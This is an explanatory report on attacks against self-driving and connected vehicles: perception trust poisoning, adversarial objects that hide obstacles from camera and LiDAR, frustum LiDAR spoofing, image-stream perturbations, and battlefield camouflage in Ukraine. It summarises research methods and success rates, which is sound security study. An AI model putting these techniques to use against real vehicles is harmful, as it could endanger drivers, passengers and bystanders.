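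From model year 2027, companies owned or controlled by China or Russia, or subject to their jurisdiction, may not sell connected vehicles in the United States. Other manufacturers may not sell vehicles that use covered software from these companies. The ban on importing their communications hardware begins with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. Manufacturers must also file declarations that they have checked their supply chains, according to the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations.

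The rule has several gaps that matter for backdoors. It exempts software components made before 17 March 2026, unless a company linked to China or Russia alters them later, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A backdoor already in an older component could therefore remain. The rule also exempts vehicles already on the road and applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which leaves out heavy trucks. When the rule came out, the Commerce Department said it planned a separate one for trucks and buses, according to The Record's *US issues rule banning Chinese Russian car tech*.

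BIS has since loosened some of the restrictions by issuing three general authorizations, which allow certain transactions without individual approval, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations*. It later amended one and created a register of approved suppliers. Companies linked to China or Russia cannot use the general authorizations without specific permission, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations*.

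BIS justifies the rule by saying that China or Russia may compel companies to share data or allow remote access to vehicles. This is a judgement about what could happen, not evidence that a supplier has sabotaged a vehicle. The backdoor experiments are not such evidence either, because the researchers planted the backdoors in their own models. The rule may still reduce the risk of backdoors by excluding some suppliers, but an attacker could compromise a data-labelling company in a country the rule does not cover.

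### False reports from other vehicles

In collaborative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. They can share raw measurements, which preserve the most detail but use a lot of radio capacity, or just a list of detected objects. Many systems share something in between: compressed numerical features that a neural network extracts from the measurements.

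A compromised vehicle can report an object that does not exist, leave out a real one or give the wrong position for one. The effect is the same as that of a creation or hiding attack, but the attacker does not need to deceive the receiving vehicle's own sensors. The receiver is most vulnerable at places such as blind corners, where it most needs the report and cannot check it.

Digital signatures solve only part of this problem. A valid signature shows that the message came from someone who holds a particular key and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the report is true. An enemy who captures a vehicle with its keys intact can sign false reports until the other vehicles stop accepting those keys. A vehicle that the enemy does not control can also sign a false report if someone has deceived its sensors. If a false satellite signal shifts its estimated position by 10 metres, the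 objects it reports will be about 10 metres out of place.

A vehicle that receives reports from several others can compare them and give less weight to one that disagrees with the rest. Some systems turn these comparisons into a trust score for each vehicle. This works against a single vehicle that sends false reports if enough other vehicles can see the same area and report accurately. With only two vehicles, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

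### Turning the cross-check against an honest vehicle

An attacker can exploit a cross-check that assumes a vehicle is probably sending false data if it disagrees with the others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, designed objects that a LiDAR detector tends to miss from one direction but detect from others. The vehicle approaching from the first direction reports no obstacle because it detected none, while its neighbours report one. The cross-check then identifies that vehicle as the source of false data, even though nobody has hacked it or forged a message.

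The researchers tested this attack, TrustFlip, on simulated traffic and on recordings from real roads, to which they added the objects digitally. The table gives the highest rate for each of three cross-checking methods, across all the objects and detection models tested. The other figures in each row, including those for the researchers' remedy, TrustReflect, come from the same detection model as that rate.

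| Cross-check and data | Honest vehicle distrusted, no attack | With TrustFlip | With TrustFlip and TrustReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, simulated | 12.9% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| MATE, recorded | 27.8% | 55.2% | 24.6% |
| MADE, simulated | 9.9% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| MADE, recorded | 9.3% | 44.4% | 10.0% |
| LUCIA, simulated | 36.6% | 57.5% | 10.3% |
| LUCIA, recorded | 29.6% | 40.3% | 8.3% |

MATE compares the objects that vehicles track over ten frames, so repeated disagreement about one object can steadily lower a vehicle's score. LUCIA compares compressed features, and averaging usually hides much of the disagreement. This generally makes it harder for an attacker to make LUCIA distrust an honest vehicle, but LUCIA may also miss a single false object from a dishonest one. The 57.5% rate came from a detection model that leaves out much of the background, so averaging hid less of the disagreement.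 With the other model tested on simulated traffic, the attack raised the rate only from 31.7% to 39.1%. Even without an attack, LUCIA distrusted an honest vehicle about 30% to 37% of the time.

Excluding a vehicle that was no longer trusted sometimes did little harm. Detection accuracy fell by up to 6 percentage points across the full set of simulated scenes, and by up to 13 points in scenes chosen to favour the attacker. The loss depends on what only the excluded vehicle can see. In a military convoy, excluding the lead vehicle could do far more harm than these average losses, because it may be the only one with a view of the road ahead.

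The attacker also needs to know the detector and the cross-check in detail, and has to keep the object at suitable angles to moving vehicles. The team built two full-size prototypes and scanned them with a real LiDAR on a closed road. The detector missed a vehicle from behind and detected one from the side, as intended, but everything was stationary. The test confirms the effect on the sensor and the detector, but the evidence about trust scores comes from the datasets.

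With TrustReflect, each vehicle first runs the cross-check on its own data and marks any area where its perception looks doubtful. The other vehicles leave that area out when they calculate trust. This reduced the attack's success by 35% to 100%, without retraining any models. But a compromised vehicle can mark an area as doubtful on purpose. The other vehicles then ignore its data about that area, so it cannot add a false object there, but it can withhold a real one without losing trust.

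## Does a sensor error survive fusion, tracking and planning?

Comparing reports between vehicles provides redundancy, as do the cameras, LiDAR and radar that most self-driving vehicles use to observe the same road. A false reading from one sensor does harm only if it gets past sensor fusion, survives tracking and prediction, and changes what the planning software does. Fusion stops many simple attacks but is much weaker against attacks designed to defeat it. Most of the evidence that these attacks would cause a crash comes from simulation.

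### The case for redundancy

Late fusion runs separate detection software for each sensor and then matches the lists of detected objects, usually by how much the boxes around them overlap. Early fusion combines the data before detection, for example by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image, so that one model can use both. Many designs fall between the two and merge the numerical features that separate networks extract from each sensor's data.

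Redundancy works well if the sensors fail independently. Suppose an attack fools each of three sensors 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But if a single cause fools all of them, they can fail together up to 10% of the time, and at 10% the extra sensors add no protection.

Even a small overlap matters. Let *p* be each sensor's chance of failure and *β* the share of failures that come from a cause common to all three. The chance that all three fail is roughly:

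$$P_{\text{all}} \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^3$$

If *p* is 10% and only a tenth of failures have a common cause, the result is about 1.1%, more than ten times the figure for independent failures.

The benefit also depends on how the software resolves disagreements between sensors. The table shows how often an attack would succeed under three simple rules if it fools each sensor independently 10% of the time.

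| Software reports an obstacle if | Hiding attack succeeds | Creation attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| At least two sensors detect it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three sensors detect it | 27.1% | 0.1% |

The rule that best protects against hitting a hidden obstacle also makes false obstacles more likely than they would be with a single sensor. Real fusion software is less rigid because it weighs each sensor's confidence, but it has the same trade-off. If a single cause produces errors in all three sensors at once, every figure in the table becomes 10%.

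### An object that both camera and LiDAR miss

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, identified an object's shape as a common cause of errors in camera and LiDAR detection. Changing the shape alters both the pixels in the image and the positions of the LiDAR points, whereas a sticker changes the image but has almost no effect on LiDAR. They computed slightly deformed versions of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, that both detectors would miss.

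This was a white-box attack on the models in Apollo and Autoware, which both used late fusion with fixed rules. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the camera and LiDAR models both missed the object, since no fusion rule of this kind can recover an object that neither model detected.

They ran four kinds of test, and only the last measured whether a vehicle would crash.

| Test | Altered object | Ordinary object |
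|---|---|---|
| Objects added digitally to 100 recorded road scenes, camera and LiDAR | Both models missed it in 91–100% of scenes | Detected in every scene |
| Full-size cube on a real road, LiDAR only | Missed in 107 of 108 frames | Missed in 15 of 99 frames |
| Small cone on a miniature road, real camera and LiDAR | Both models missed it at 18 of 20 positions | Missed at 1 of 20 positions |
| Apollo driving in a simulator, 100 runs | Collision in every run | No collisions |

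Random deformation of a similar size hid the cone in only 8% of the digital scenes, so the detectors were not failing on just any damaged cone. Objects designed for one pair of models also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time, which suggests that an attacker could succeed without exact knowledge of the target. However, all four pairs were combinations of the same two LiDAR models and two camera models, so many of the pairs shared a model.

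The miniature test is the only physical evidence that covers both sensors, but its short range is a serious limit. At full scale, the cone would have been 3 to 3.5 metres from the vehicle. Cao, Wang and colleagues give the braking distance at 25 mph as 7 metres, so a vehicle at that speed would already have been too close to stop in time. Their evidence that the cone stays hidden from farther away comes from digital tests, in which the average success rate was above 95% at distances from 5 to 35 metres.

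The attack also left out radar, which might still trigger a car's automatic emergency braking. The researchers reply that this braking is unreliable, citing a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes. They add that a car that stops in time may be hit from behind.

Zhu and colleagues extended the idea to radar in a paper at the 2024 MobiCom conference. Khan and colleagues report in their review that Zhu's team used specially designed objects to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time, hiding a real object from a system that fuses all three. Adding a third kind of sensor therefore doesn't guarantee that the sensors will fail independently. The review gives no success rate for the attack, so it doesn't show how close the attack comes to the worst case in the arithmetic above.

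### False points that agree with the camera

An attacker may not need to deceive every sensor if a false signal in one is consistent with a true signal in another. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who has no knowledge of the perception models, cannot affect the camera, and can only add up to 200 false points to the LiDAR data.

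The researchers first tried placing a false car without regard to what the camera could see. Fusion defended well against this, and for some algorithms the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. The camera had no evidence of a car at that position, so the software discarded the points. This result is some of the best evidence that fusion can stop an attack on one sensor.

Their frustum attack gets around this by exploiting the camera's inability to measure distance directly. An object of height *H* at distance *Z* has this height in the image:

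$$h = \frac{f H}{Z}$$

In a camera image, a car 1.5 metres high at 20 metres looks as tall as an object 3 metres high at 40 metres. A camera's detection of a car therefore fits an object at any distance within a frustum, a region that widens as it extends away from the lens. If false LiDAR points fall within a real car's frustum, they match the camera detection, and the fusion software may take them for the car.

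The attacker needs to know only roughly where the real car is, which someone watching the road could judge. In an analysis of more than 75 million attack scenarios, Hallyburton and colleagues found that all eight algorithms they tested were significantly vulnerable, including five that combined camera and LiDAR. A random cluster of false points worked about as well as one shaped like a car. Existing defences against LiDAR spoofing did not detect the attack.

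The attack can add a false car, hide the real one or make it appear to be somewhere else. Some fusion designs allow only one three-dimensional object for each camera detection, so if the software uses the false points, the real car disappears from its output. A car that seems closer than it is may cause emergency braking, while one that seems farther away or in another lane may cause a collision.

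The researchers showed with real equipment that the attack was physically feasible, and tested its effect on driving with Apollo in a simulator. Newer LiDARs may be harder to attack in this way, because even a random cluster has to be fairly compact and random pulse timing can scatter false points over several metres. Checking an object's size against its distance should also help, since a car that seems to have moved from 20 to 40 metres away would have to be twice as large to look the same, though a small shift would probably pass.

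### Can radar make up for a bad camera image?

Even if the sensors fail independently, the fusion software has to make good use of the ones that still work. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine camera and radar data, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. They altered recorded data from one sensor at a time.

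The attacks were black-box and fairly crude. For the camera, the researchers used blur and lens distortion rather than patterns computed against a model. One kind of blur imitated the effect of sound waves on a camera's stabilising mechanism. For the radar, they removed points, added false ones or changed the distances of existing ones.

The table compares the weakest vertical motion blur in the study with the removal of 70% of the radar points.

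| Model | Measure | Change with blurred camera images | Change with 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection score | −20% | −3% |
| CRN | Detection score | −14% | −3% |
| RC-PDA | Distance error | +48% | +4% |
| DORN | Distance error | +104% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | +251% | +3% |

The study's text gives the 251% increase as the effect on distance estimation, but that figure is for the worst-affected model. RC-PDA's error rose by about a fifth as much.

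The radar attacks had little effect largely because the models made little use of radar. The detectors typically propose objects from the camera image and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filters out false radar points, but it also means that the radar is not an independent way of finding obstacles. If the camera misses an obstacle, a genuine radar return from it may have no effect.

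The detection results may understate the danger ahead of the vehicle. Most of the strongest camera attacks left both detectors at about 75% of their normal score. Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, so much of the remaining score may come from objects in view of the other cameras. They did not test tracking or driving.

They suggest that fusion software should measure how much the sensors disagree and rely less on the one that seems unreliable. For an object at distance *d<sub>c</sub>* according to the camera and *d<sub>r</sub>* according to the radar, with typical errors *σ<sub>c</sub>* and *σ<sub>r</sub>*, one measure of disagreement is:

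$$e = \frac{|d_c - d_r|}{\sigma_c + \sigma_r}$$

If the camera places an obstacle at 30 metres, give or take 3, and the radar places it at 20, give or take 1, then *e* is 2.5. The two estimates are much further apart than their usual errors would explain, but *e* does not show which sensor is wrong. Zhou and colleagues propose comparing each sensor with a forecast based on earlier frames, but did not test the idea. An attacker who introduced an error slowly might also corrupt the forecast, as in the attacks on satellite positioning.

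### How often do researchers test fusion?

Few published attacks have been tested against sensor fusion. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed in April 2026, 41 manipulated the input to a sensor. Only seven attacked a system that combines sensors, and two of those concerned positioning rather than object detection.

Sixteen of the 48 studies recommended fusion as a defence, but Khan and colleagues object that these studies gave no evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question. In the frustum attack, for example, the same fusion software that rejected a badly placed false car could accept one that matched the camera data. Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage of tests partly to cost and to the difficulty of synchronising attacks on several sensors. Manufacturers also seldom let academic researchers examine their fusion software.

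The review's own experiment does not fill this gap. The review proposes using an infrared laser to make a camera detect a false pedestrian while a second signal adds matching points to the LiDAR data. The researchers did not build any of this, but instead pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded image and inserted a cluster of points at the same position in the LiDAR data. The detection model then detected a pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74.

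That experiment may not have tested fusion either. The model was PointPillars, which the same review elsewhere describes as processing only LiDAR data. Hallyburton and colleagues also classify it as LiDAR-only. If the researchers used the standard version, the pasted picture did not affect the result. The simulation also ignored the filters that keep much infrared light out of a vehicle's camera.

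In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a different set of 121 papers. Researchers had tested only four of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against sensor fusion. A high success rate against a camera or LiDAR alone is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a vehicle that uses both.

### What tracking does with a brief error

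Detectors sometimes miss a real object or report a false one, so trackers commonly wait for several detections before accepting a new object and keep an existing object for a while after its detections stop. As a result, a detection error in a single frame rarely matters.

This makes success per frame a poor guide to what a vehicle will do. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and an attack lasts two seconds. The tracker accepts a new object after three consecutive detections and deletes an existing one after five consecutive misses. If each frame is independent, the chances are:

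| Attack's success in each frame | Detector misses the object in all 20 frames | Tracker never accepts an object it had not yet tracked | Tracker deletes an object it was already tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 21% | 25% |
| 90% | 12% | 98% | 99% |

If an attack works in 90% of frames, the detector will probably still report the obstacle at least once in two seconds, but the tracker will almost always discard those isolated detections. At 50%, the attack usually fails. These thresholds are examples, and a different tracker would give different results. As with road signs, real frames are not independent.

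An attacker can also exploit the tracker's memory of earlier frames. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe attacks that make a detector report an object slightly out of place for a few frames. The tracker registers the shift as movement and may keep following a false path after the detections return to normal. Most researchers studying these attacks assumed that the vehicle used only cameras, so it is uncertain how well the attacks work against sensor fusion.

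Changing an object's label can be enough to disrupt tracking and prediction. Apollo and Autoware both make it harder to match a detection to an existing track if the object's label has changed. In an experiment on a recorded scene, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction software to use. Uber's test car had a similar weakness in 2018.

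The researchers changed the label directly in the software, so they did not show that a physical object could cause the same change in a vehicle with several sensors. But changing an object's label generally requires less precision than hiding the object completely, and both sensors can still detect it.

### How prediction and planning absorb or amplify an error

Prediction can turn a small error in position into a large one. Suppose a tracker places a parked car half a metre closer to the vehicle's lane than it did half a second earlier. This implies a sideways speed of one metre per second. If the prediction software projects that speed three seconds ahead, it will place the parked car another three metres in that direction, which may be in the vehicle's path.

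Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a physical demonstration of this kind of attack, in which a team placed objects around a parked car to disturb its detection by LiDAR. The errors led to a false prediction that could make an approaching vehicle brake hard, even though the car was not moving.

The same attack might fail against a complete driving system. Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting where it will go, and may make no prediction for an object moving too slowly. Earlier attacks fooled a type of neural network that Apollo uses only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Otherwise, it relies mainly on the lanes to predict where other vehicles will go. These features make Apollo harder to attack on an ordinary street, but rubble or dust over the markings could make it use the vulnerable network more often.

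Many of the components after detection exist to correct brief faults, so an attacker usually also has to keep an error consistent while the vehicle and the other traffic move. Researchers who attacked prediction found it much harder to sustain an error over six frames than to cause one in a single frame.

Timing errors can survive the later stages even when no false object is added. Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data in one recorded scene by a second, and the fusion model missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in a second, so the camera and LiDAR data would differ noticeably. In another recorded scene, an error of less than a metre in the vehicle's own position made the software predict that another car would accelerate towards it. Each experiment used one illustrative case and no vehicle that could respond, so the results show that these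 errors are possible but not how often they would cause a crash.

Whether the planning software reacts to an error depends on the situation. Failing to detect an obstacle directly ahead is dangerous almost anywhere, but a missed road sign, a late detection or a false prediction matters only if other traffic is where the error could cause a collision. An attacker relying on one of these lesser errors has to create that situation or wait for it.

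Some attacks on planning involve no perception error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite research that found positions where an ordinary object would make planning software brake or detour unnecessarily. Overly cautious planning rules cause this even when every sensor detects the object correctly, so better fusion would not help.

The review used expert judgement, not measurement, to trace each attack's path through the vehicle's software. Fifteen specialists checked examples based on papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% judged them correct or largely correct on each point. Only 53% were satisfied with how the method represented uncertainty. The review excluded end-to-end driving models, which may have no separate tracker or planner to correct an error.

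### Measuring crashes and needless stops

Only a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle's decisions affect what its sensors record next, can show whether an attack causes a crash. If the vehicle brakes, it approaches the obstacle more slowly and has more chances to detect it. Tests on recorded data miss this effect because the vehicle follows the same path whatever the software decides.

The same attack on a sensor can lead to very different outcomes. In the LiDAR simulations described earlier, vehicles without coded pulses crashed or avoided crashing depending on how far from the obstacle the attack began, which an average success rate per frame would not show.

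Cao, Wang and colleagues' closed-loop comparison of the altered cone with an ordinary one is clear, but every run used the same simulated single-lane road and the same version of Apollo. The repeated runs show that the result is reliable in that setting. They provide little evidence about other roads, and none about whether radar would have intervened on a real vehicle.

A useful test would vary the speed, the road and the distance at which the attack begins, and compare each result with the same journey without an attack. It would count needless stops separately from collisions. If researchers count only collisions, a vehicle that brakes whenever its sensors disagree will appear secure, even though an attacker can stop it at will.

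A low error rate per frame can also be misleading when a single error can stop the vehicle. If the software processes ten frames a second and wrongly orders a stop in one frame out of 100,000, its accuracy is 99.999%, but the vehicle would stop without reason about once every three hours, even with no attacker present.

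## What would an adversary use in a war, and what has been used so far?

An attack that works in a laboratory is useful to an army only if soldiers can set it up in the field and it does the job better than a mine or a felled tree. In the war in Ukraine, patterns have appeared on trucks and aircraft, apparently to hide them from drones and missiles by confusing machine vision. Reports on the ground robots used there describe mines, drones and mud stopping them, but no confirmed attack on their perception.

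### Hiding a vehicle from the air

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by the US research organisation RAND, examined whether an enemy could use adversarial inputs to hide a valuable vehicle from American surveillance.

The team first tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small classifier to sort tiny images into ten kinds of object, such as cars, ships and dogs, then altered the images digitally. A white-box attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%. A black-box attacker, who had to guess the model's design and train a substitute on other data, still cut it to 18%, not much better than the 10% expected from random guessing.

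An attacker who knew either the training data or the model's design, but not both, did only two or three percentage points better than in the black-box attack. Secrecy therefore did little to protect this model. But the attacker could change every pixel, which nobody can do to the view from a passing drone. The images were also very uniform, which the researchers suggest may have made the substitute model unusually similar to the original.

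In the outdoor test, the researchers fixed printed patches to a Jeep, laid others along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had designed the patches with full knowledge of three detectors, and in digital tests the patches had reduced detection to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patches confused the detectors only below about 100 feet (30 metres), because above that height the camera could no longer pick out the pattern.

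A patch's width in an image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so a patch that spans 30 pixels at 30 metres spans only three at 300 metres. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues estimate that hiding something from a surveillance aircraft at a realistic distance would take a pattern at least the size of a football field, which rules out hiding anything that moves.

They add that even a nearly perfect patch would not hide a moving vehicle from video. If the camera records *f* frames a second and the patch works in a share *p* of them, the average time between correct detections is:

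$$T = \frac{1}{f\,(1-p)}$$

At 30 frames a second, a patch that works in 99% of frames fails on average once every 3.3 seconds. The researchers consider that failure rate enough for well-designed software to follow the vehicle.

According to a footnote in the study, the estimate treats errors in different frames as unrelated. Successive frames look almost the same, so a patch would tend to fail in several frames in a row and then work for a long stretch. The average number of detections would not change, but some gaps between detections could be much longer than 3.3 seconds.

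A gap of that length also matters more for a self-driving vehicle than for a drone. A drone can circle for minutes, so a detection every few seconds would show where a truck is heading. A self-driving vehicle approaching an obstacle at 30 km/h covers about 28 metres in 3.3 seconds, and its tracker may ignore a single detection. If the tracker needs three detections in a row, as in the previous section's example, and errors are independent, it would take about nine hours on average to register the obstacle. A patch that could not hide a truck from a drone might therefore hide an obstacle from a vehicle, if anyone could make one that reliable.

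The study's doubts about patches therefore apply less to self-driving vehicles than to aircraft. It covered only attacks that hide something, and left decoys and false objects for later work. It did not test a camera on a ground vehicle, which may come within a few metres of a pattern and record it in detail. Even at close range, though, most of the altered signs described earlier failed to fool production cars.

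### Attacks through the camera's data stream

Distance matters much less if the attacker can alter the image after the camera has recorded it. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf tested this at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024). They had recordings of nine vehicles, including a tank, armoured carriers and a pickup truck, at 1,000 to 5,000 metres, and used those up to 4,500 metres in their experiments.

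The researchers computed one faint pattern that an untrained viewer would be unlikely to notice and laid it over the whole picture. A pattern computed only from vehicles at 1,500 metres cut the detector's score at the other distances by 89% on average, while random noise of the same strength cut it by less than 1%. The paper's abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95% across distances, but the median of the results listed in the paper is 90%. At 4,500 metres, the longest distance, the detector scored only 0.10 out of 1 without any attack, so there was little detection left to disrupt.

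The pattern was much less effective on images from a different camera or from the same kind of camera at a different time of day. The table shows the average reduction in the detector's score for patterns computed from two of the nine vehicles.

| Pattern computed for | Used on infrared by day | Used on infrared at night | Used on visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared by day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
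| Infrared at night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

These tests did not involve painting vehicles, so they do not contradict RAND's result with the Jeep. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model and access to the camera or its output, so this is a network intrusion rather than an attack that alters the physical scene. Van Lier and colleagues consider such access unlikely in a well-protected military system but warn that the consequences could be severe. RAND's researchers left out such attacks and noted that someone already inside the network could do more destructive things than hide a vehicle.

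### Striped trucks and tyres on bombers

Around the end of May 2026, pictures appeared online of Russian military trucks with white stripes or swirls over dark paint, even on the wheels. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, compared them with the patterns that the British navy painted on ships in the First World War to make their course and speed hard to judge. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Ukraine had recently stepped up drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of the drones, the US-made Hornet, reportedly flies into a target that software may have flagged and an operator has chosen.

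Neither report quotes a Russian official explaining the stripes, so their purpose is an inference. But their timing fits, and it is hard to think of another use for paint that makes a truck easier for people to spot.

Experts who spoke to RFE/RL thought the paint could work. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, said a pattern missing from a detector's training images would certainly affect its performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed, but expected each design to work only briefly, because Ukraine could retrain its software on pictures of striped trucks.

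Newdick adds that paint may not affect infrared cameras, and that Ukraine could train its drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield resembles them. Such training could endanger civilians, because software trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle, according to an expert quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*.

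None of these reports gives a measured effect, such as how often drones missed striped trucks compared with plain ones. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting. It also said that a person authorises every strike. If so, the stripes could at most stop the software from pointing out a truck, because an operator looking at the picture would easily recognise it.

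In about August 2023, Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of bombers and strike aircraft at its bases. Observers suspected the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare camera images with stored pictures of a target. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called a plane with tyres on its wings a classic example of something that many vision models have difficulty identifying.

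Newdick treats her remark as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. The remark is informed support for the idea that tyres can confuse a model, but she gave no figures, and it does not show that any missile missed because of the tyres.

If the presumed purpose is right, the stripes and tyres are adversarial inputs, but not adversarial patches, because there is no sign that anyone computed them against a particular model. Both were aimed at drones or missiles, and success against those would not carry over easily to self-driving ground vehicles. A drone that fails to recognise a truck may fly past it, but a ground vehicle only needs to detect that something is in the road, which its LiDAR or radar can do whatever the object's colour.

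### How much do Ukraine's ground robots drive themselves?

Ukraine's uncrewed ground vehicles carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Monthly supply and evacuation missions rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August and 31,398 in October, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*. The UA.News article attributes the January and August figures to the National Guard alone, but the January figure is about a third of the national total for that quarter, so it probably covers all of Ukraine's forces.

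People drive nearly all of these vehicles remotely. *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* (Kyiv Independent, July 2025) described them as not autonomous and quoted a commander who said each one needs a crew. The best-known successes have also relied on remote control. *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) reported that one armed robot held a front-line position for 45 days. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) described another operation, in which Russian soldiers surrendered to robots and drones whose pilot was miles away.

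The clearest exception is a supply mission by Lava, a regiment of Ukraine's National Guard. The regiment described the mission as the first of its kind in combat. According to *93% of route without operator*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, the vehicle drove itself for 93% of a 20-kilometre route, and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. UA.News and UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* left out the operator's part and reported nearly 20 kilometres without intervention. The figures come from the regiment, and one successful journey does not show how often the system would fail.

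A second robot had driven the route and scanned it with LiDAR to build a 3D model. The supply vehicle followed this model while its cameras identified the road, its edges and obstacles, and software decided how to drive. An operator could correct the route, set speeds and take over. The regiment wants one person to supervise several vehicles and hopes to rely less on a continuous link such as Starlink satellite internet.

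Some of the attacks described earlier could in principle affect this design. A false obstacle might stop the vehicle, and shelling could make the scanned model outdated before the supply run begins. The enemy could prepare an attack more easily if it noticed the robot that scans the route, or if operators kept using the same road. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* quotes a man who had seen supply crews use one route for half a year. But an enemy who knows the route can also mine it or wait there with a drone.

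An operator who checks the video can overrule the software, which protects the vehicle against some deception. This is harder when one operator supervises several vehicles, and impossible if the enemy cuts the link. The most dangerous attack may combine the two methods, with the enemy jamming the link just as a false obstacle makes the vehicle need the operator's help.

### What stops them in practice

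Mines, small attack drones, gunfire, lost communications and difficult ground often destroy these robots, according to the defence publication War on the Rocks. In March 2026, a robot near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to reach a wounded soldier about 12 kilometres away and bring them back, averaging roughly 2 km/h. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived.

Slow vehicles on open ground are easy targets. UNIAN gives vehicle prices from about $1,000 to $64,000, and reports that a platoon commander worried about the expense when his unit lost three or four in a week. The danger starts well behind the front, and Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield* describes the most dangerous zone as 15 to 20 kilometres deep. Some of the drones that hunt vehicles there trail a fibre-optic cable, so jamming cannot cut them off from their pilots.

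Robots also break down without enemy interference. A robotics commander quoted by Euromaidan Press said many models work in trials but fail on their first real missions because their electronics overheat or their parts are weak. Long routes and mud add to the strain.

Remotely driven robots also lose communications outside Ukraine. In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, a former member of a bomb-disposal team recalls that lost communications were the most common reason the team's robot failed. Buildings and ditches blocking the signal caused much of the trouble. Kirichenko considers ground robots harder to jam than aerial drones, so jamming may account for fewer failures on the ground than in the air.

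Russia and Ukraine also interfere with satellite positioning. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes heavy GPS jamming during Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive that used ground robots extensively. Ukrainian troops set up radio beacons to keep their aerial drones flying. The same jamming could reach a ground robot's receiver, but Ryan does not report that it stopped or misled one. As with the Gulf robotaxis, interference across a region does not prove an attack on a particular vehicle.

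### Adversarial inputs compared with simpler means

The table compares several methods an enemy could use to stop a self-driving vehicle. The comparisons are inferences from how each method works, because none of the studies above tested them side by side against a vehicle.

| Method | Cost | Reliability | Deniability | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pattern or object | Cheap to copy, expensive to develop | Uncertain, and a software update may end it | High if it looks ordinary | Any vehicle that runs the same software and passes it |
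| Smoke | Low | Good against cameras, poor against radar, and brief | Moderate, since smoke is common in battle | A short stretch of road |
| Decoy | Ranges from paint to a full-size model | Good until the enemy learns to recognise it | Low once someone inspects it | One decoy can mislead several vehicles |
| Obstacle or person in the road | Very low | High if the vehicle cannot go round | High where rubble is common | One road at a time |
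| Jamming | A transmitter and its crew | High against a weak signal, none against a cable | Low, since the enemy can locate the transmitter | Every affected receiver in range |
| Gunfire, mines and attack drones | Moderate for each vehicle | High if they hit, whatever the software | Low | Usually one vehicle at a time |

A real obstacle can have much the same effect as a creation attack without deceiving a sensor. Bates's 2019 master's dissertation, *Driverless Vehicle Security*, assessed the risks to self-driving military supply vehicles in a desert war. One of the attacks it rated highest was a person walking in front of the vehicle to make it stop so that the enemy could capture it. The rating came from a scoring method, not a test. The attack also depends on the vehicle being programmed to stop for people, and a remote driver under fire might not stop.

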